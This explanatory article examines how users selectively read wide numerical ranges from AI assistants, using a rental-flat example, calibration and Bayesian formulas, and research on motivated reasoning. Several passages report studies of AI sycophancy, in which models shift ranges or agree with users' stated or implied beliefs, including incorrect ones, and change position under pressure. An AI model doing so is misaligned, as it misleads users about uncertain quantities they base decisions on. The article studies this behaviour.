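# Wide uncertainty ranges from AI assistants and selective reading by motivated users

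## What does it mean to read a range selectively?

People often ask AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the cost of a renovation or next year's income from a small business. An assistant that is unsure can answer with a range, giving a lower and an upper value that it says the quantity lies between, ideally with a stated probability. It can also describe several scenarios. Some models give ranges without being asked. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) report in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting, that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did this for questions such as the population of Montreal in 2027.

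Reading a range selectively means treating part of it as more likely than the source's information supports because one wants the true value to fall there. A wide range gives readers some freedom to choose an estimate, and a reader who hopes for a high number may choose one near the top. This is a form of motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects how people seek, weigh or remember evidence.

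The idea comes from research on risk communication. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) report two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected how they judged the likelihood of different values in an ambiguous numerical range. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers and fluid intelligence. Most research on how people read ranges, including this paper, predates today's chatbots, but the studies below of leading questions and flattering answers concern AI models.

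### Range, coverage and calibration

Suppose an assistant gives a range and attaches a probability of 90% to it. One outcome cannot show whether the 90% was right, since a true value outside the range should turn up about one time in ten anyway. Checking takes many questions. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. For N questions with lower ends l, upper ends u and true values y, Qin and Andriushchenko compute it as

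coverage = (number of questions with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

A source is calibrated if its 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), a study of rough estimation problems, applies this standard to 95% ranges.

Calibration alone does not make a range useful. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, a forecaster who always answered "between minus infinity and plus infinity" would have perfect coverage but provide no information. A wide range from a calibrated source is still informative because it reflects how little the source knows. Both studies found that the models they tested fell short of their stated coverage. The following example assumes a well-calibrated assistant, so any error comes from how the user reads the range.

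### The rental flat

A user really wants to buy a flat and let it to tenants. The user asks an assistant what annual return the flat would make after all costs, as a percentage of the money invested, and the assistant answers "between −3% and 9%". This is intended as a 90% range, with a 5% chance of a lower return and a 5% chance of a higher one. The underlying distribution is roughly normal (bell-shaped), with a central estimate (the best single guess, usually the median or mean) of 3%. The assistant gives the user only the two endpoints.

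The same money would earn 4% in another investment. For a buyer who considers only the expected return, 4% is the decision threshold, the value at which the better choice changes. Real buyers also care about risk, effort and where they might want to live later, but this simple rule makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Based on the assistant's information, the flat is the worse investment, with roughly a 39% chance of beating the alternative.

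The user can only guess from the two numbers how the probability is spread within the range, because many distributions share the same ends. A normal curve that fits them has a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, and about 59% of its probability lies in the middle half of the range, between 0% and 6%. If the 90% were instead spread evenly across the range, the middle half would hold only 45%. A lopsided curve with the same ends could have a median of 1% or 5%. A source could be calibrated with any of these shapes, and they would support different decisions about the flat.

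Readers make different assumptions about how likely the values within a range are. Across three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found substantial variation in the distribution people perceived behind a range, with more numerate people more likely to see something roughly normal. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviewed this work and reported that most people saw either a uniform or a normal distribution, while some saw a U shape, with the ends more likely than the middle. None of these shapes would by itself settle the decision about the flat, since the average stays at 3% as long as the reader imagines something symmetric. But to someone who pictures a uniform distribution, a return of 8% looks just as likely as one of 3%, so they can settle on 8% more easily.

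### Measuring a lean

To compare readers across questions, one needs a measure of where in the range they end up. The position score does this. When the upper end is the congenial one, as with the flat,

position score = (estimate − lower end) / (upper end − lower end)

When the reader hopes for a low value, as with a repair bill, the numerator becomes the upper end minus the estimate. Either way, 0 means the estimate is at the end of the range the reader least wants, and 1 means it is at the end the reader most wants.

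The assistant's centre of 3% scores (3 + 3) / 12 = 0.5, and the 4% threshold scores 7 / 12, or about 0.58. The gap between the centre, at which the user would leave the money where it is, and the threshold for buying is one percentage point, or one twelfth of the range. A user who settles on 5% scores 0.67 and buys, and can truthfully tell a doubtful spouse that the assistant's range includes 5%. Such a small shift changes the decision largely because the threshold is close to the centre. If the other investment paid 8%, the threshold would score 0.92, and only a reader who settled near the top of the range would buy the flat.

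A position score shows where an estimate falls in the range, but not how the reader arrived at it. If the source's distribution is lopsided, a faithful reader will not score 0.5, so the estimate should be compared with the source's own centre. Even a clear gap from that centre is not selective reading unless the reader's wish caused it. A user could also buy the flat after misunderstanding the range, relying on a prior, asking a leading question, or receiving a sycophantic answer.

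### Four lookalikes

Many people misunderstand ranges even when they have no preference about the true value. In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018) surveyed 101 honours and graduate students, most of them in psychology, about confidence intervals, the ranges that researchers report around an estimate. The students had no stake in where the true value lay. When offered six shapes for the likelihood within a 95% interval, 31% mistakenly chose a flat one. In another task, a quarter of the students made the interval shorter when asked for more confidence, although it should get longer.

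Readers sometimes focus on one end of a range because they misunderstand what the range represents. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, describe an experiment by Savelli and Joslyn with temperature forecasts. When a graphic showed the range and a separate key gave the probability, people tended to focus on one end, apparently because they mistook the range for the difference between day and night temperatures. The tendency was much weaker when the range and probability appeared together in text. In the flat example, a user may similarly read −3% and 9% as the returns in bad and good years, which would even out over time, when the assistant is expressing uncertainty about the average return over the years.

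A misunderstanding is recognizable because it does not follow the reader's wishes. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and Slovic in which a message put the most likely cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water at 1 in a million, with a range from zero to 10 in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one, though few people hope for a higher risk of cancer. Someone who habitually believes the top number would score near 1 on the flat and near 0 on the drinking water.

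Misunderstanding and wishful thinking can still act together. In the 2017 study by Dieckmann and colleagues, motivation had less effect when the correct interpretation was clear, which suggests that people's wishes influence their reading more when they are confused about what a range means. Hart and colleagues also mention people who deliberately dwell on the extreme values to influence political decisions. Such people may understand the range correctly, so their public statements are poor evidence of what they believe.

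A reader's prior, meaning what they believed about the quantity before seeing the answer, is harder to tell apart from a wish. A sensible reader takes their prior into account. Suppose the user has talked to landlords in the same street and expects 6%, based on information independent of the assistant's. If the two estimates are normal and equally uncertain, the standard rule is to average them, which gives 4.5%. The position score is then 0.63, and the user buys the flat. A user who knew nothing about the street and reached 4.5% by wishful thinking would have the same score.

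Priors and wishes also tend to go together, since people often already believe what they would like to be true. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated them on political questions. Each participant first gave a median, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying the answer was above or below that number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. To a participant who gave an honest median, both messages were equally likely from either source, so the prior gave no reason to trust one message more than the other. Yet in this experiment with about 1,000 Americans, participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. This is good evidence that wishes can act separately from priors, but it concerns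 trust in political news, and a buyer weighing a flat may behave differently.

A leading question introduces the distortion before the user has a range to read. Suppose the user asks, "What could this flat earn if I manage it well?", and the assistant replies "between 1% and 11%". The user takes the middle, 6%, and buys. The position score relative to that range is 0.5, which shows no bias, even though the question assumed good management. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) likewise traces some of the confirmation bias in chatbot use to how users word their prompts.

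Users may do this without intending to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of and to write a search term for it. The terms leaned towards what people already believed (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8% of participants said they had meant to confirm their beliefs. In another study, they randomly assigned people to read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of two oppositely slanted queries. Beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy then differed by about half a standard deviation in the direction of the query, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. The slant came from the query, not from a weakness peculiar to this older model.

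Leung and Urminsky ran a check that helps separate the effect of what people search for from the effect of how they read the results. They assigned 251 people to search for the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both, then showed everyone the same balanced Google results without telling them. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the earlier differences on that topic had come from what the searches returned. They expect people to be less open to balanced information on topics where they actively resist changing their minds, which may well include a flat they have already fallen for.

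Slanted wording affects models even when it carries no hint of what the user wants. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models of modest size, keeping the facts of a case fixed and varying the question. In one example, a customer wants to sue a chain of shops, and the expected answer is that the matter concerns courts, not consumer issues. The model said yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?". Kim and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, because the model is reasoning from an assumption built into the question and is not under social pressure.

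An assistant's answer is sycophantic if it gives "between 1% and 11%" to a user who wrote "I've fallen in love with this place" but would have given "between −3% and 9%" to a hesitant buyer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic if, given the same content, it would have produced a different output had the user expressed a different stance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) counts answers that align with implied beliefs as well as stated ones. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which simple remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

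The effect of a leading question is hard to distinguish from sycophancy in practice. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models frequently shift towards an asserted answer whether or not the user presents it as their own belief, so an outsider who sees a shifted range may be unable to tell which one caused the shift. Selective reading is easier to distinguish from both because it happens after the answer is written. One can hold the answer constant and ask whether the same reader, with the same prior and the same grasp of ranges, would have reached a different estimate if they had wanted a different outcome.

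Every reader of a printed forecast sees the same two numbers, so wishful thinking can affect only how they interpret the range. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the user can ask again, reword the question or object until the assistant changes the range itself. Researchers already measure how quickly models change position under sustained pressure, for instance with SYCON Bench, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

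## How do wishes shape conclusions when the evidence leaves room?

Even if the assistant never changes its range, a person who wants a high return still has to turn "between −3% and 9%" into a number they can believe. Psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly with questions about politics, health and their own abilities, and economists have used games played for money. Their experiments did not involve AI assistants, so applying the results to someone reading an assistant's range is an extrapolation.

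Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to be rational, and to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They accept that conclusion if they find enough support for it, but otherwise they often have to accept one they dislike.

In Kunda's account, a wish affects which memories and rules of thumb come to mind. Someone who wants to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, and may come up with a theory of why their personality suits academic life. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from earlier work by Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

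A user who wants the flat may remember a colleague who did well from letting and forget another who spent a year trying to collect rent. They may also decide that a careful landlord like them will have fewer empty months. These are reasons to expect a return above the central estimate of 3%. Because 6% is well inside the range, the user can settle on it and feel they have been fair. The assistant's distribution does put the chance of a return above 6% at about 21%. If the assistant had answered "between 1% and 5%", with the same 90% probability, that chance would be under 1%, and the colleague's success would be a much weaker argument for 6%.

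Memory may matter less than Kunda's example suggests. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered welcome information only slightly better than unwelcome information, with large differences between studies. They find the clearest evidence of motivated reasoning at a later stage, when people judge information they already have. People may apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome information, or they may accept the welcome part quickly and examine the rest more closely. A buyer who did the latter would quickly accept the 6% figure but ask whether the assistant had allowed for rising rents in the 1% figure.

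Kunda separates wanting a particular answer from wanting the right one, and reviews evidence that wanting the right one makes people more careful. In several experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. In two studies by Tetlock, this worked only when people were told before they saw the information. A buyer who knows from the start that they must explain the purchase to a doubtful spouse might therefore read the range more carefully than one whose spouse objects later.

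Wanting to be right can sometimes make judgments worse. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. In most of the studies she describes on the desire for accuracy, people had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so the studies do not show what happens when someone wants an accurate answer but also hopes for a particular one. More recent work that Hutmacher and colleagues review suggests that paying people for accuracy, or reminding them to be accurate, reduces motivated reasoning to some degree.

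### Elastic justification

Kunda's account implies that looser evidence should give wishes more influence. Hsee (1996) made this prediction more specific in *Elastic Justification*, distinguishing justifiable factors, which people think they should take into account, from unjustifiable ones, which they want to take into account but know they should not. Unjustifiable factors should have more influence when the justifiable ones are "elastic", meaning ambiguous. Two studies in different contexts found this effect and suggested that people were justifying the judgment to themselves. Hsee had applied the same idea a year earlier to decisions involving tempting but irrelevant factors.

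Suppose the buyer is choosing between two flats purely as investments, and the second has a beautiful balcony that tenants would not pay extra for. If the first were certain to return 5% and the second 4%, the buyer would have to take the first or admit to choosing the second for its balcony. If the assistant gives ranges of "between −1% and 11%" and "between −2% and 10%", the midpoints are still 5% and 4%, but the ranges overlap almost completely. The buyer can then choose the second flat for its balcony and justify the choice by saying, truthfully, that it may well earn more.

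People stretch what they tell others in a similar way. Four experiments looked at how people report uncertain information that only they have. The vagueness of the information limited how far they stretched the values they reported, even when what they stood to gain or lose by misreporting stayed the same. How justifiable a stretched value seemed helped explain the effect. A buyer who tells a spouse "it could easily make 6%" may privately expect less.

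### When the odds are unknown

Economists have used dictator games, in which one player (the dictator) decides how much money another receives, to test whether people take advantage of ambiguity. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) gave dictators a choice between a fairly even split and a less generous option, in which the recipient's payment depended on a lottery with a 50% chance of paying out. The odds were the same for all dictators, but only some knew them.

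Dictators chose the unfair option more often when they did not know the odds of the recipient's lottery. This is surprising because people usually prefer gambles with known odds. The dictators also overestimated what the recipient would get on average from the ambiguous lottery, which made the unfair choice look kinder than it was. *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper (Haisley and Weber, 2005), reports that they did this even though they earned money for accurate estimates.

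The effect vanished when Haisley and Weber held dictators to the attitudes to ambiguity they had before they had a motive to favour it. Those attitudes were negative, as is usual, so the result supports the idea that the motive caused their later, more favourable view. It also suggests that buyers might do better to decide how to treat a wide range before they see one for a flat they love, though buying a flat is very different from playing a dictator game.

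Later experiments cast doubt on whether unknown odds matter more than known ones. In *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019) point out that dictators may give less under ambiguity because they value an uncertain gift less, not because they are using the ambiguity as an excuse. They also note that Haisley and Weber's dictators estimated the recipient's payment after choosing, so some may have remembered their choice in a flattering way. They also discuss a 2017 study by Cettolin and colleagues, in which dictators behaved much the same whether or not they knew the odds.

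Garcia and colleagues used a method from Exley to distinguish using uncertainty as an excuse to keep money from ordinary dislike of uncertainty. They first found the donation X that each participant valued as much as receiving €10. Participants then compared lotteries, some paying €10 to themselves and others paying X to a charity, with certain payments to themselves or to the charity. If a participant values a charity lottery at 45% of X when the alternative is a certain donation, then to be consistent they should value it at 45% of €10 when the alternative is money for themselves. If the figure drops to 35%, the participant is discounting the lottery more heavily when doing so lets them keep the money.

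Participants did make excuses of this kind, especially when the uncertainty concerned their own payoff. They did so no more when the odds were ambiguous than when they were known. This held both when the probability was completely unknown and when participants knew it lay within a certain interval, which is close to the range an assistant gives. If the same holds for the flat, replacing the range with "a 39% chance of beating the other investment" would not be enough to stop a wish from influencing the decision. But the comparison is loose, because Garcia and colleagues measured how much people valued a gamble, while selective reading concerns what people believe about its outcome.

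Uncertainty can also make people more generous. Engel and Goerg (2015), in *If the Worst Comes to the Worst*, gave each dictator €10 and varied what dictators knew about the recipient's own money. In the baseline, the recipient was certain to have €5. Dictators gave more than this baseline would suggest in most of the uncertain versions, and the most when they knew nothing about the recipient's money. They seemed to be thinking mainly of the chance that the recipient would go home with nothing. The uncertainty was about the recipient's need and did not result from the dictator's choice, which may explain why the result differs from Haisley and Weber's.

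A buyer who misjudges a flat bears the loss, whereas a player in a dictator game who misjudges a lottery still keeps the extra money. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, Carpenter proposes that people reason in a motivated way only as far as practical life allows. Carpenter also suggests that wishes bias reasoning only when they touch on a person's identity, though Hutmacher and colleagues consider this unsettled. On either view, a buyer might be less biased than the player or a political partisan. But the buyer enjoys planning to own the flat now and would bear the loss only years later, so the financial risk may do little to make the estimate more accurate.

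### A reader with a prior and no wish

The main rival explanation is that people's conclusions come from their existing beliefs rather than their wishes. By the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning were arguing that this could explain every supposed example. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism of the earlier work. For example, a student who usually does well may blame a bad mark on an unfair exam because their past results make that explanation seem more likely. The 2025 review by Hutmacher and colleagues describes the same problem in current research, because people's prior beliefs and wishes so often favor the same conclusion.

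The problem is especially serious for wide ranges, because a perfectly rational reader should rely more on their prior when a source is less certain. Suppose the reader's prior is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and the assistant's range comes from a normal distribution with centre c and variance r². If the assistant's information is independent of the reader's, Bayes' rule says to multiply the two curves. The reader's new belief about the return x is then proportional to

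exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(c − x)² / 2r²)

The result is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the slope of the logarithm to zero gives

(x − m) / s² = (c − x) / r²

and solving for x gives

posterior mean = w × centre + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + range variance)

The weight w is the share of the reader's answer that comes from the assistant. It is one half when the reader and the assistant are equally uncertain. As the assistant's range gets wider, w falls and the reader stays closer to their prior.

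Two hypothetical readers with no preference about the flat expect returns of 0% and 8%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the prior variance is 9. A 90% range extends about 1.645 standard deviations on either side of its centre. The assistant's original range of 3% plus or minus 6 points therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.65 and a variance of about 13.3, which makes w about 0.40. Narrowing the range to plus or minus 2 points reduces the variance to about 1.5 and raises w to about 0.86.

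| Prior mean | Estimate after "−3% to 9%" | Estimate after "1% to 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 8% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

After the wide range, the first reader expects 1.2% and leaves the money where it is, while the second expects 6.0% and buys. Their position scores are 0.35 and 0.75. Both have followed the rules of probability, so the difference doesn't show that one dislikes the flat and the other loves it. After the narrow range, both expect less than the 4% threshold and neither buys. With these priors, the second reader buys whenever the assistant's 90% range is wider than about plus or minus 2.5 points.

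Elastic justification and the formula both predict that hopeful buyers will end up with higher estimates than doubtful ones, and that the gap will grow as ranges get wider. This pattern therefore does not show that buyers are reading selectively. A better test is a reader whose prior is centred on 3%, the same as the assistant's estimate, because the formula gives them 3% however wide the range is. If they want the flat and their estimate rises as the range widens, their prior cannot explain the rise.

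All of this assumes that the assistant's range is independent of what the reader already knows. Someone who got the 8% figure by talking to landlords in the street probably has information the assistant lacks, but someone who got it from the same property websites the assistant used would be counting that evidence twice. So would a user who typed the landlords' figures into the prompt and received a range that already reflected them. A reader who thinks the assistant has all the relevant evidence, and has weighed it properly, should adopt its distribution outright. Both readers in the example would then expect 3%, whatever they believed before. Judging whether a reader is biased therefore requires knowing both their prior and what they thought the assistant knew.

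Researchers have tried to measure beliefs and wishes separately. In a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, which the 2025 review describes, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgments. Measuring them separately does not fully separate their effects, since wanting a policy to work may lead someone to believe it does. Randomly assigning wishes to people would avoid this problem.

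Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, combines the two explanations in a mathematical model. In the first stage, a person unconsciously works out the probability of each hypothesis from their prior and the evidence, as in the formula above. In the second, they unconsciously choose which hypothesis to believe, in a way that resembles Pascal's wager. They weigh how much they would gain from believing each one if it were true and if it were false:

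value of believing A = sum over hypotheses H of V(A, H) × P(H)

Here V(A, H) is the value to the person of believing A when H is true, and P(H) is the probability from the first stage. The person consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the highest value.

Suppose that, for the buyer, believing that the flat will beat the other investment is worth 10 if it does and 2 if it does not, while believing that it will fall short is worth 4 either way. If the buyer adopts the assistant's wide range, they put the chance of success at 39%. Believing that the flat will win is then worth 0.39 × 10 + 0.61 × 2, or about 5.1, so the buyer believes it even though the flat will probably fall short. With the range of 1% to 5%, the chance of success drops to about 21% and the value of that belief to about 3.6. This is less than 4, so the same buyer with the same wish concludes that the flat will fall short.

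In Kunda's account, a wish affects which evidence people use, while in Rigoli's model it affects their conclusion after they have weighed the evidence. In both, a narrower range can limit the wish's influence, at least when the centre of the range falls short of what the reader hopes for. Rigoli's model is meant to make the theory more precise, not to settle how much wishes matter. Rigoli finds the evidence for their influence compelling but describes the debate as "far from settled".

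### Do people learn more from good news?

A user may then ask the assistant for more detail and receive both good and bad news. Many researchers have argued that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad, a pattern known as asymmetric updating. A buyer who did this might raise their estimate by one point on hearing that rents were rising, but lower it by only half a point after equally strong evidence of high repair costs. Over a long conversation, their estimate would drift towards the end of the range they preferred, even if the news was balanced overall.

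Hutmacher and colleagues review two objections to this research. Some critics argue that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact of how the experiments work, which Garrett and Sharot dispute. Sommer and colleagues argued in 2024 that wishes may not be able to influence the updating step itself. They propose that people first distort the evidence, by choosing what to look at and how to interpret it, and then update normally on the distorted version. The buyer might decide that the repair figures come from older buildings and then reasonably give them little weight. The final estimate would be too high in either case, but if Sommer and colleagues are right, an intervention should target how the buyer interprets the figures.

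More recent evidence suggests that people do resist unwelcome corrections. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the UK a quiz about news on immigration, climate change, inequality, and science and public health. Participants then retook the quiz with an informative but sometimes wrong report on the correct answer to each question. They were generally slow to revise their answers, and when the report contradicted an answer, they were less likely to give it up if it suited their views.

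Some of this resistance may come from firm priors, since people with strong views on a subject often have beliefs to match. Thaler's experiment on political news is better evidence here because it separated wishes from priors. Cefala and colleagues also found that overconfident people responded less to new information. That would slow learning from good and bad news alike, so someone who ignores a correction may just be too sure of themselves.

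Wishes may also affect conclusions mainly by leading people to avoid bad news. In *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022), participants played a game in which they should have been suspicious of what another player told them. Compared with a neutral version of the game, they were less suspicious when suspicion led to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, but no more suspicious when it led to a flattering one. A buyer might similarly avoid thinking about the bottom of the range without inflating the top. Their estimate would still rise, because leaving out the lowest returns raises the average.

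### Does skill with numbers help?

Studies disagree on whether people who are good with numbers are more or less prone to wishful thinking. Dieckmann and colleagues found that they are more likely to picture a range as roughly normal, so they should realize that 8% is less likely than 3%. But skilled reasoners may also be better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. Several studies by Kahan and colleagues found more motivated reasoning among people with better numerical or reasoning skills. Other studies have found less, or no difference.

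Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, separated two kinds of error that could explain part of this disagreement. In two studies with 556 and 1,198 people in the UK, participants gave their views on stricter rules to cut CO2 emissions and evaluated data from two fictitious studies, one showing that emissions fell under such rules and the other that they rose. Errors that favoured a participant's own view suggested motivated reasoning. Participants who gave the same answer for both fictitious studies had failed to see that the results were opposite, regardless of what they wanted to be true.

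Participants' views predicted how they read the data in both studies, and neither numeracy nor a taste for effortful thinking made a difference. But numerate people were better at seeing that the two studies had opposite results. This is consistent with Dieckmann and colleagues' finding that motivation affected how people read ranges even after accounting for numeracy. It suggests that teaching people what a 90% range means would prevent some misunderstandings but might not stop them from favouring the end they like.

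Cefala and colleagues measured ability by a test of abstract reasoning and by level of education, and found that its effect depends on the topic. Across all topics, more able people gave more correct answers, even when those answers went against their own views, but the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was no smaller. On science and public health, the gap was larger among more educated people, and people who scored higher on the reasoning test were more reluctant to accept corrections they disliked.

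The likely reason is that more educated people held stronger opinions on that topic, as Cefala and colleagues found. They suggest that views about science may be more closely tied to the identity of people with high ability. If so, ability makes bias worse only where people care a lot about the answer. They also compared their results with earlier studies that used easier questions, and concluded that motivated reasoning is stronger when the material is harder. An investor who is good with numbers and takes pride in spotting bargains could therefore be at more risk of bias than a casual buyer, especially if the assistant's answer is hard to follow.

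## Do readers lean toward the end of a range they like?

In the experiments most relevant to this question, participants read forecasts, made-up news stories or messages from other players in a game. None of these experiments involved AI assistants either. To detect a lean, researchers need to know where in a range readers settle when they have no preference.

### Ranges with nothing at stake

Dieckmann and colleagues (2015) studied how people picture the distribution behind a range and found similar results whether the uncertain quantity was an outcome or a probability. A landlord who reads "a return between −3% and 9%" therefore faces the same ambiguity as one who reads "a 10% to 40% chance of an empty month". Simple graphs made people's pictures of the distribution more alike.

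Some people are unsure how likelihood is distributed within a range. Kalinowski and colleagues asked students how they had answered questions about confidence intervals. Of the 68 who gave informative replies, 26 mentioned a normal distribution, while eight thought all values inside the interval were equally likely. One student had assumed that distance from the middle made no difference, found the normal curve more sensible after seeing it drawn, and ended with "now I'm just confusing myself". A reader this unsure could easily be swayed by what they want to be true.

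Other readers do not notice whether they have seen a range. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, gave 272 people invented news stories about the cancer risk from a fictional pollutant. Some stories gave a single number, either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Others added that the true risk could be as low as a tenth of that number, a thousandth of it, or zero. Participants could reread the story while answering. Even so, among those who said the story stated a risk, 58.5% of those who had read a single number said it was a range, and between 17% and 29% of those who had read a range said it was a single number.

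These ranges extended only downwards, so a reader who wanted reassurance could have found it there. Yet adding a range had no detectable effect on how risky people thought the pollutant was. The pollutant's source did have an effect, as people rated a natural radioactive gas as less risky than a chemical from a waste site. The range's lack of detectable effect is only weak evidence against selective reading, because readers had no personal stake in a pollutant they had never heard of. Johnson and Slovic also thought the stories might not have made the uncertainty noticeable enough.

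Distrust may have played a part in the follow-up study by Van der Bles and colleagues, in which about half of the respondents took the highest figure as correct. About 40% of the sample did not think the government was telling the truth, and about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. Readers who suspect an agency of playing down a danger have a reason to believe the worst figure it gives, even if they don't want that figure to be true.

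Readers may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment with a fictitious news article in which the width of the range did not affect how much people trusted the number or its source. They suggest that people who know little about a subject may be unable to tell whether a given amount of uncertainty matters, and that people who are not basing a decision on a number may simply sort it into "certain or not". A buyer considering a flat has more reason to look closely at the range.

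### Climate beliefs and the shape of a range

The 2017 paper by Dieckmann and colleagues, which covered global warming among other topics, comes closest to testing selective reading. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the paper found that people's existing beliefs about warming shifted how they interpreted the distribution behind a range toward those beliefs.

Since the effect survived the controls for numeracy and fluid intelligence, the main question is whether the cause was a wish or a prior. One might think that priors could not matter here, since the question is about the source's distribution and not the reader's own belief. But a reader who trusts the source can reasonably use a prior to guess what the source had in mind. Suppose a user is unsure whether the assistant's range of −3% to 9% has more of its probability near the top or near the bottom. The user thinks there is an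 80% chance that the flat will return more than 3%, and expects a competent assistant's distribution to lean the right way 70% of the time. The probability that it leans towards the top is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A user who puts the chance of a return above 3% at only 20% would arrive at 0.38. The two users assume different probability distributions for the same numbers, but neither is engaging in wishful thinking.

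Dieckmann and colleagues found a weaker effect when they made the correct interpretation clear. This result fits both explanations. Readers who know the source's distribution don't need to guess it from their priors, and they also have less freedom to read the range the way they want.

Climate change also differs from the flat in why a reader might like one end of the range. Someone who campaigns for stronger climate policy presumably doesn't want the planet to warm quickly, so reading a forecast as leaning towards high temperatures supports their view of the world but is otherwise bad news. For a buyer who has fallen for a flat, a high return would be welcome and would also vindicate their judgment. Research on worldviews may therefore be better evidence about the wish to have been right than about the wish for a good outcome, which could influence readers more or less strongly.

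Evidence on verbal probabilities, which often stand for ranges, is mixed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. Van der Bles and colleagues describe research by Budescu and colleagues in which the typical reader took it to mean about 65% to 75%. Interpretations varied widely, and the variation was related to readers' prior beliefs about climate change. By contrast, *Verbal probabilities*, a study of phrases such as "likely" and "almost no chance", reports no detectable effect of political orientation on people's best estimates. More conservative participants gave slightly wider ranges, but the correlation was only 0.05. This null result does not contradict the climate findings, because people's politics gives them a reason to prefer one estimate only when the statement is politically charged.

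One health study gives weak evidence that people lean toward the end of a range they prefer when the outcome is personal. Han and colleagues told people their risk of colon cancer as either a single number or a range around it. A range in text made people more worried on average, but van der Bles and colleagues report that people with an optimistic disposition were less worried by the range than by the single number. Perhaps they focused on the lower end. However, the study measured worry, not how high people thought their risk was, and optimists may have expected a lower risk to begin with.

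Strong prior beliefs can keep even expert readers from adopting a range. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers showed negotiators and policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference a summary of climate models' forecasts for 2100, then asked for the probability that the temperature would fall within each of four ranges. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs, but this tendency was weaker when they saw the individual models' estimates alongside the range. Overconfidence could explain the result at least as well as wishful thinking. An AI user with firm views about the local property market might hold on to them in the same way.

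These findings are difficult to combine. Kause (2021) reviewed research on communicating uncertainty about climate change and found that studies differed substantially in what they treated as uncertainty and how they measured people's responses. Even when a study of worry and a study of perceived shape both concern ranges, one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

### A game with a rank that matters

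Hagenbach and Saucet avoided part of the problem by randomly assigning whether readers had a reason to care about the answer. They recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, who first took an intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles. Half then became senders and the other half readers, and each played ten rounds with changing partners.

In each round, the sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and sent the reader a message about it. The message could be any set of consecutive numbers that included the true one. A sender who saw a 3 could send "3", "1, 2 or 3" or "2, 3, 4 or 5", but not "1 or 2". These messages resemble ranges that always contain the truth. The reader then guessed the number, to one decimal place if they wished, and earned more the closer the guess was:

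reader's payment in euros = 5 − |guess − true number|

For some readers, the number was their own rank on the intelligence test compared with four other people, with 1 as the best. For others, it was the rank of a randomly assigned number and had nothing to do with their performance. Senders did not know what the number meant, and readers knew this. Both groups of readers had the same financial reason to be accurate, but only the first group had a reason to hope for a low number.

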